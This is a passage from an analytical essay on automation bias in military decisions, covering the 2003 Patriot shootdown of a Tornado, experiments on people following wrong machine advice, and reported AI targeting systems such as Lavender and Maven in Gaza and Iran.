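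The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, using criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado coming in to land happened to meet these criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

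The crew depended on a false output and had very little with which to test it. One of the characteristics the computer used to recognise a missile was the lack of a reply to a radio challenge, so the crew's challenge was not the independent check it appeared to be. The silence came from a broken transponder and gave them no second reason to believe the symbol.

The Patriot could also have challenged the aircraft in Mode 1, which all the coalition's aircraft were using, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It is hard to know how much the codes would have helped, because the board thought the most likely fault in the Tornado was a power failure in the identification equipment, which might have disabled both modes.

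The Tornado's crew also depended on equipment that misled them. The navigator had checked his switches at the right times, but some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for returning without a working transponder, but he could have used them only if he had known that his was broken.

The battery's crew launched the missile. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which could suggest that the computer fired by itself, but in the British summary autonomous operation means that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters. This sense is distinct from both the machine's autonomy and the operator's. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board considered it likely that a fuller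 picture of the airspace would have helped them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

Their training made independent judgment even less likely. The Army had taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had learned to recognise threats in general, but the training had not concentrated on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had no way to know this, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

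The Register (2004) quotes a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology". The Ministry's summary describes them as fully trained, which is more troubling because an inexperienced crew needs more training, while a crew that trusts a system because it was trained to is doing what its instructors wanted.

Firing would have been right if the symbol had been correct, so Rooksby's objection about the French police does not apply here. The crew followed their rules and could hardly have been expected to know better. The board lists eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the aircraft's route, but the summary does not name anyone responsible for them. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Caplin (2004) also called the battery's mistake a misidentification,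 without separating the crew from the computer.

Central Command gave a simpler explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials said the transponder's failure had caused the misidentification, and its investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures. The failure was certainly necessary to the accident, but a missing reply is ambiguous, and someone had decided that a computer should treat it as evidence of a missile.

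The British could fix problems on their own side more easily than on the American side. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's transponder by challenge and reply after take-off, and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. The board asked for closer planning of airspace. None of the recommendations in the published summary would narrow the Patriot's criteria. The board relied on British liaison officers to follow up on American changes.

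On 2 April, less than two weeks after the Tornado loss, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Register reports that two missiles were involved. A faulty transponder in one Tornado cannot explain this loss. Showing whether the two losses had a common cause would require comparing how the battery classified each aircraft and what each crew could check.

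### The cases that no inquiry counts

Both inquiries worked backwards from a disaster. They can show that a crew relied on a screen or a colleague shortly before killing people by mistake, but not how dangerous such reliance generally is. Suppose that 19 out of 20 crews trust their systems. Even if trust made no difference to the number of accidents, investigators would find a trusting crew in about 19 accidents out of 20. To measure the danger, they would need to compare these crews with others who trusted their systems and were right, but nobody holds an inquiry when there has been no accident.

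Fogarty recorded that American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the Vincennes fired, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in one week that July, or about 7,600 a month if that week was typical. Crews therefore left almost every airliner unchallenged. The figures do not show whether this was because they trusted their displays, consulted a schedule or paid no attention to aircraft so far away.

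Near misses are recorded mainly when somebody complains. On 8 June, the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised, so Fogarty could include the incident in his findings. If the second aircraft had been a few miles further away, the incident might not have been recorded.

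Inquiries also have trouble establishing what would have happened without an error. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false reports of a descent had settled Rogers's decision to fire. Crist, who had the same tapes and testimony, thought the last such report might have been pivotal. Rogers said it was one piece of information among many, but by then he knew he had shot down an airliner, and memories of those minutes were unreliable. Several of his crew sincerely remembered the airliner as below 8,000 feet when he fired, although it was above 12,000.

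Cases in which crews were right to depart from their systems are the hardest to find. Petrov's became public only in the 1990s, and the inquiry heard about the men on the Sides only because another ship had fired. The Register quotes an account of another possible case from the Patriot units, in which a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" If the crew held fire, they may have saved an aircraft without its pilot ever knowing about the danger.

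## Experiments on following a machine that is wrong

Accident investigators rarely study crews who were right to trust their systems. Experimenters can count the cases where trust was right as well as those where it was wrong, because they decide in advance when the machine will be wrong. Since the 1990s they have given students, pilots, doctors and cadets computer advice that was sometimes false, and recorded whether the participants followed it. The participants followed a lot of the false advice, but in some experiments they would have done worse without the machine.

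### What the experimenters have to count

To measure over-reliance, experimenters count how often people follow an output that is wrong. They also have to count how often people reject one that is right, because anyone can avoid following wrong outputs by ignoring the machine. They need to know how well people do unaided, since people might have made the same mistakes without the machine. If a participant already agrees with the output, experimenters can't tell whether he followed it, so some ask for his own answer first, then show him the output and let him change his answer.

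People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, they miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radar crew overlooks a low-flying bomber because no alarm sounded. In an *error of commission*, they act on a false output.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also separates a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which the article associates with negligence, people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to get. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. By these definitions, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed neither form, because they had almost no contrary evidence to look at. Many of the experiments test whether people check an output when they can, so they don't show what people do when they can't.

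### Students with a 94 percent reliable aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it to the aviation industry as a warning about seductive displays. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint.

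Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that it made mistakes, and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. The average results were:

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
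| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a false instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The aided students followed about 65 percent of the false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them. On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82 percent reliable when the true figure was 94 percent. So a person can underrate a machine and still not check it, perhaps because the joystick task takes up his attention.

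The aid nevertheless helped overall. With it, the students handled about 11 more events correctly among the 88 where it was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would still have helped until it was wrong about one event in five. But this calculation counts every event equally. If following a false instruction had meant firing on an airliner, the gains on other events would not have justified the errors.

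Doctors show a similar pattern. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (BrainFacts) describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. AI assistance prevented far more errors than it caused, raising their accuracy from 87.2 percent to 96.4 percent, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the mistakes that remained.

### Missile planners short of time

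The engineer Mary Cummings, who coined the term "moral buffer", applied this research to weapons. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. In an early test of a decision aid for these controllers, more automation did not necessarily improve their performance, and there were signs of automation bias. The designers had been using the analysis partly to decide which steps not to automate.

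Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, expected people who were short of time to rely more on the computer. Participants matched missiles to missions. Under time pressure they used the automation more often, but showed no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem. This gives limited support to the worry about hurried operators, because people can use a planning tool more often without accepting its mistakes.

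### Enemy or friendly aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a much larger group a task closer to the identification officer's. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right about half the time. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

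People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people who knew a little and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

These figures combine switches to the right answer with switches to the wrong one, so someone who rarely switches may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as knowledge of AI increased. A more serious problem is that the average participant identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, with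 no time limit and nothing hidden, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Most participants could not really do the task, so it was understandable that they listened to an adviser that someone had apparently tested.

### The same aircraft at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

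Even these rates include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. If first answers were about as accurate as they had been during practice, civilians who started with the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the AI contradicted them, and cadets did so about a tenth of the time. These are rough estimates, and the cadets' figure rests on only 20 errors.

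Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have been better at identifying aircraft, since they identified 77 percent of them in practice and the civilians 52 percent. However, practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation. The dates also complicate the comparison, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common and their mistakes well known. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little since 2022, but young people at university may be an exception.

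The cadets also responded more than the civilians to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, however, the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets' response was sensible, but it relied on a description they could not check. If an army tells its crews to trust a system, well-trained people may be the most likely to believe it.

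### A robot that disagreed at random

The aircraft in the easier rounds had enough visible features for a careful person to catch the AI's mistakes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) came closer to van den Hoven's epistemic niche in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then decided whether to launch a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

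The robot agreed with participants in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, 135 students reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and 423 online volunteers did so 67 percent of the time. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent, and the volunteers' from 65 percent to 41 percent. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a machine that gave its answers in a text box. When the robot agreed with them, participants felt about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

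Holbrook and colleagues call this "overtrust", which it is by the standard of someone who knows that the robot is guessing. But the participants did not know that, they were unsure what they had seen, and most of them thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to a better judge is reasonable, as Hardwig argued about experts.

They had one possible clue, which was how often the robot disagreed. If a person is right 72 percent of the time, the robot is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, then they agree with probability

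0.72 × *m* + 0.28 × (1 − *m*).

A robot that guesses has *m* = 0.5 and agrees half the time, while one that is right 90 percent of the time agrees about 68 percent of the time. Over the experiment's 12 rounds, the first would agree about 6 times and the second about 8. Nobody could reliably notice that difference, but it would be obvious over 1,000 rounds. A unit that recorded its operators' own judgments before showing them the output could therefore detect a very bad system without learning the truth about any target.

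Operators can check a machine only while their judgments stay independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors when they worked without it. In one experiment, the errors did not decline over the unaided rounds. An officer who has used a flawed identification program for a year may agree with it because he has learned its mistakes.

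### Advice about whom to save

The participants in all these experiments wanted to know a fact, such as whose aircraft they were looking at. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a machine can also change a soldier's view of what he ought to do. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months in a command-and-control simulation with an adviser that helped them check targets and assess threats. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets had to choose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from killing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths in total, to killing all the civilians, with 4 million.

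The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human advisers had about the same effect. Some cadets said they distrusted a computer's morals, and one wrote that the robot "only sees the end goal". Very few said they were just following the adviser.

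Changing one's mind after hearing a recommendation isn't necessarily a loss of moral autonomy. The advice may have raised something the cadets had not considered, and many gave reasons of their own. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Still, after three months of practice with the adviser, nearly half of the cadets changed their answers to a question about killing civilians, and most of those later changed back. Designers who display an "engage" recommendation should not assume that the operator's moral views will be unaffected by it.

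### People who stop listening

There is also good evidence that people trust machines too little. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes in its forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not seen its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*.

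Feedback may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants never saw the robot make a mistake. An air-defence crew that sits through false alarms in peacetime may come to distrust its system, as Petrov did. An operator who recommends bombing targets and never learns what was in the buildings gets no such feedback. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

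Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44 and 45 percent. These rates are hard to use because many of the "rejections" were probably rounds in which the participant was already right and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they counted about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner, but Aegis had made no such identification.

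### What makes people check

Experience gives some protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience worse at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In another study, however, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias. These participants then followed fewer false directives (errors of commission) but missed just as many unannounced events (errors of omission). This is what one would expect if people can learn to question an instruction in front of them but cannot stay suspicious whenever nothing happens. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which is discouraging for armies that rely on a second person watching the same screen.

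According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations work best when they make users verify the output for themselves, but can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the advice, or giving it only on request. This kind of design reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but a missile crew may not have time for it.

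Telling people that they were responsible had little effect in two experiments. In a hiring experiment described by BrainFacts, showing users several separate ratings instead of one overall score helped, but stressing that they were responsible for the final decision did not. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered cues that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent.

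### Can a student stand in for a missile crew?

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by saying there was no reason to think military personnel would identify aircraft differently. Their own later experiment is the best evidence against this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a tendency exists, and those on pilots and radiologists show that professionals have it too, but they don't measure how often a particular army's crews will accept a false label.

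Cadets are a better substitute for serving operators, but these cadets had not spent months on a system that was nearly always right, and they were not under attack. Real danger might make people examine the evidence more carefully, or make them less able to examine it. Training also matters, and the cadets had learned to use AI with caution, while the Patriot crew in 2003 had learned to trust their system and fire early. The West Point experiment also did not test errors of omission, so it does not show whether the cadets would have noticed an attacker that the AI had missed.

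Participants also had no inquiry to fear. According to the argument that departing from an output is a moral risk, operators will follow outputs they doubt because they could not justify doing otherwise. None of these experiments tests that. Mosier and colleagues came closest, but their pilots were accountable for their performance in general, which gives a pilot as much reason to check the automation as to obey it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, discusses accountability as a problem for designers of military systems but does not settle how operators respond to it.

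A direct test would vary which decisions people have to explain. One group would have to defend every departure from the machine's output to a panel of officers, and another would have to defend every decision to follow it. Before acting, participants would state privately how likely they thought the output was to be true. If people follow the machine partly because they fear having no justification for departing from it, the first group should follow more outputs they think are false than the second.

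Kahn and colleagues mention a related gap in the research. Standing procedures may require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and false outputs will then lead to wrong decisions even if no individual operator is biased. The researchers propose testing this with teams in a laboratory.

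## AI target recommendation in recent wars

In the early weeks of the war in Gaza in 2023, a program called Lavender picked out suspected militants for the Israeli military. Israeli intelligence officers say the army told them to treat the program's choices more or less as orders, which would be a standing procedure of the kind Kahn and colleagues had in mind. The Israeli military denies this.

The United States has since used a larger system, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Lavender and Maven collect data, score people or label objects, and list the results. An officer reviews the list, and pilots or missile crews carry out the strikes. How much the officer can contribute depends on whether he can inspect the grounds for an output, whether he has time and another source of evidence, and what happens to him if he refuses.

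### How Lavender chose people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reported the testimony of six officers who had worked with the Israeli army's targeting software. They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a commander, find his address and establish when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target. It had not kept track of the junior members, and nobody could have investigated tens of thousands of them by hand.

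Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Its developers trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists clues that a machine like this might use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The commander wrote that people choose the clues at first, but the machine eventually finds clues itself.

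Anyone whose rating exceeded a threshold became a possible target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. According to the officers, a reviewer made a quick check and the name then went into tracking software called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when the man entered his family's house. Aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night.

A reviewer could not tell from a rating what the program had learned. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". He thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians whose communications resembled those of rescue workers. Another common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son or brother and the program attributed the phone's history to the wrong man.

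### Ninety percent of what?

According to the officers, intelligence staff tested Lavender about two weeks into the war by checking a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it was correct for 90 percent of them. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. This resembles the validation by experience that Lederberg had recommended to Weizenbaum.

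The Israeli staff checked people whom Lavender had already selected, so their test measured the share of its selections that were correct. In this respect it was better than a manufacturer's overall accuracy figure, which can hide a large share of false labels when real targets are rare. With a sample of 300, the true figure would probably lie within about three or four percentage points of 90 percent, so chance is not a serious concern.

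But the army kept changing the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tested threshold selects 20,000 people, 10 percent of them civilians, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 more, 30 percent of them civilians. The list then contains 7,100 civilians, or 19 percent, but a reviewer relying on the original test would still think the figure is 10 percent.

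The test results also depended on whom the staff counted as a Hamas operative. One officer asked whether the term included a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left it years ago. Anyone who counted such people would have marked some of the program's worst mistakes as correct.

Even a correct label did not settle whether a strike was right. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Rooksby's point about the French police applies here, because if it is wrong to kill fifteen people in order to kill one low-ranking soldier at home, a false belief that he was a soldier cannot excuse it. An officer needed no knowledge of Lavender to see that. (The Israeli military says that it weighs the expected civilian harm for each target individually.)

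### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by voice, because Hamas has no women in its military wing, so a woman on the list was probably an error. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

Checking that each target was male could do little about the errors he described. It would not catch a man wrongly selected because he was carrying his brother's old phone. If 20 of every 100 people wrongly selected were women, removing them would reduce the share of errors on the list from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

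B. no doubt had other work, but nothing in the situation forced him to review each target in 20 seconds. Sixty such reviews take only 20 minutes. An air-defence crew has two minutes because a missile may be on its way, whereas most of these men would still have been in Gaza the next day. Another officer, who defended the practice, said that it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant. The army could have given its reviewers longer by carrying out fewer strikes, so in this case it had largely created van den Hoven's epistemic niche itself.

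The reviewers could also consult the raw intelligence, as officers had in earlier wars, but they were no longer required to.

The officers describe pressure from above to produce more targets ("They really shouted at us," B. said), but none describes a punishment for rejecting a name. An officer called C. said a cancelled strike hardly mattered because another 36,000 people were waiting, so rejecting one name may have had little consequence for a reviewer. But he would have needed some reason to reject that particular name, and he had not seen the evidence for any of them. Adding names was much easier. One officer put about 1,200 people into the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and only later thought of it as a serious decision.

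B. did not consider this a scandal. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone there had lost people. His worry was reasonable, and an angry soldier might well have been wrong more than 10 percent of the time. But B. also said that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." This comes close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer.

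### What the Israeli military denies, and what outsiders can confirm

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement to The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It said the database is not a list of people the army may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The IDF also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. A few days after Abraham's report, according to UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations.

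Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it when preparing targets. The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. Israeli media reported on the lecture at the time, and Abraham obtained a recording. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. He also said that people of flesh and blood make the decisions, which supports the military's version.

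The most damaging details have not been independently confirmed. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second figure may come from B. alone. Fortune (2024) noted that all the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says that nobody could fully judge the reports unless the IDF opened its systems to inspection. It nevertheless suggests that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is evidence about the quality of the outputs but not about how long anyone spent reviewing them.

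Both accounts may be partly true, since the IDF describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also tries to reconcile the two. If the written rule demanded an independent examination while superiors accepted a voice check, reviewers had to break the rule to keep up with the targets. After a wrongful strike, the army could then point to the directive and blame the reviewer.

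Much less is public about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings rather than people as targets. The Israeli military has written about it in its publications. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats a claim from +972 that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". A reviewer can at least look at an aerial photograph of a building, but the photograph may not show whether militants meet inside. The reviewer then depends on the same intelligence that the program used.

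### From drone footage to strike options

Project Maven began in 2017 to help American analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google was the original contractor but left after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system now overlays satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops, and when an operator picks out a threat, it compares the available weapons and offers the commander strike options. It draws on more than 150 data feeds, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports more than 20,000 military users by mid-2025, though without a clear source.

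Maven gives its operator more to inspect than a Lavender rating did. If the software marks an object as a missile launcher, he can open the image and check. He may find the combined information much harder to judge, because several of the 150 feeds can repeat one original report and look like separate confirmations.

Operators can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language, and in early 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude supplied the answers. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, describes Claude as recommending targets, giving coordinates and ranking them by priority. An officer can therefore ask why one building ranks above another and receive a fluent reply. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, though, models often left out what had determined their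 answers. The officer can judge the ranking more reliably by using the reply to find the underlying image or report and examining that.

Bloomberg reported in 2024, as quoted in The Conversation's *Gaza war*, that an operator using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. The operator may have had as much time to think as before if the software did the tedious part of the work, but the figures do not show whether this was the case.

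### The campaign against Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). She quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, as saying that AI had helped shorten steps from hours or days to seconds. Brennan believes analysts must still know when to question the machine.

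The pace alone does not show whether reviewers had time to check the targets. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. At that rate, twenty reviewers working twelve hours a day would have about 42 minutes for each target. Staff had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Calculating the time reviewers actually had would require knowing how many there were and what other work they had to do.

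It is unclear whether the reported staffing figures for Maven apply to Iran. Money.bg says that Maven allowed about 20 people to do in hours a job that had taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Republic World gives the same numbers but attributes them to earlier exercises and a comparison with the 2003 Iraq war. If they do apply to Iran, the work was not only faster but also done by a much smaller staff, which was less likely to include someone who had studied a particular town.

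The worst known error of the campaign was in the southern city of Minab, where an American Tomahawk missile probably hit a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Money.bg reports that the strike killed more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. People familiar with the Pentagon's preliminary findings said the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the base since about 2017, and its bright murals were visible from above.

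It is not clear whether Maven recommended the school or only passed on an old record, or whether anyone looked at a recent image. More than 45 Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to demand an explanation. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But an outdated database entry could also have misled planners using paper maps, as the false reports misled officials about Cambodia. Here, however, another source existed, and anyone with an internet connection could have consulted it, but nothing in the record gave a reviewer a reason to do so.

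By November, former officials were saying in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the armed forces mainly used such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who rejects a doubtful target, even correctly, does not help meet that goal.

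For the three systems, the public evidence on the operator's position comes to this:

| | Lavender | Gospel | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he inspect the grounds? | The raw intelligence existed, but officers say they did not have to read it | Not publicly known | He can open images and reports; the ranking is harder to trace |
| Does he have time? | About 20 seconds by one officer's account, at a pace the army chose | Not publicly known | As little as 45 seconds in 2024; unknown for Iran |
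| Does he have another source? | Yes, but superiors accepted a voice check | Perhaps an aerial image, which may not show who uses the building | Many feeds, which may share an old error |
| What follows a refusal? | Pressure to produce more targets; no reported punishment | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The argument about moral risk depends on the bottom row, which contains the least information. An army could fill it in by publishing how often reviewers reject an output and how their superiors respond.

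### The quarrel over Claude

Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept using Claude and, Money.bg reports, admitted that it depended on the system too deeply to give it up in the middle of a war. Weizenbaum had given a similar warning in 1972, that a government could not promptly abandon a program it depended on.

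Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, and in October 2026 it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI to replace Anthropic.

The dispute was about whether a person must make the final decision to use force. Anthropic said this was necessary because the technology was not yet reliable enough to act without one. An operator who approves a target every 45 seconds would meet that condition, and the dispute did not address how much he should know before approving it. A change of model would affect him more directly, because what he had learned about when Claude makes mistakes might not apply to its successor.

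### The case for more software

Militaries argue that without these systems a person has to decide on less evidence, because no analyst can read 150 feeds. Under a revised American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026, AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate a report. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, targeting experts also suggest that software could automatically check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

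A check like that might have saved the school in Minab. It would give the reviewer what Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a rebutting defeater, even if he had not suspected anything. Software can make an operator more independent by showing him that two sources disagree, so reducing the amount of software does not always increase his independence.

The best-documented benefit so far is to American aircrews. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time it takes threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot can sensibly obey a warning he cannot check, because he loses only a little time if he turns away from a false threat, but the same readiness to obey would be a bad habit in someone who approves strikes.

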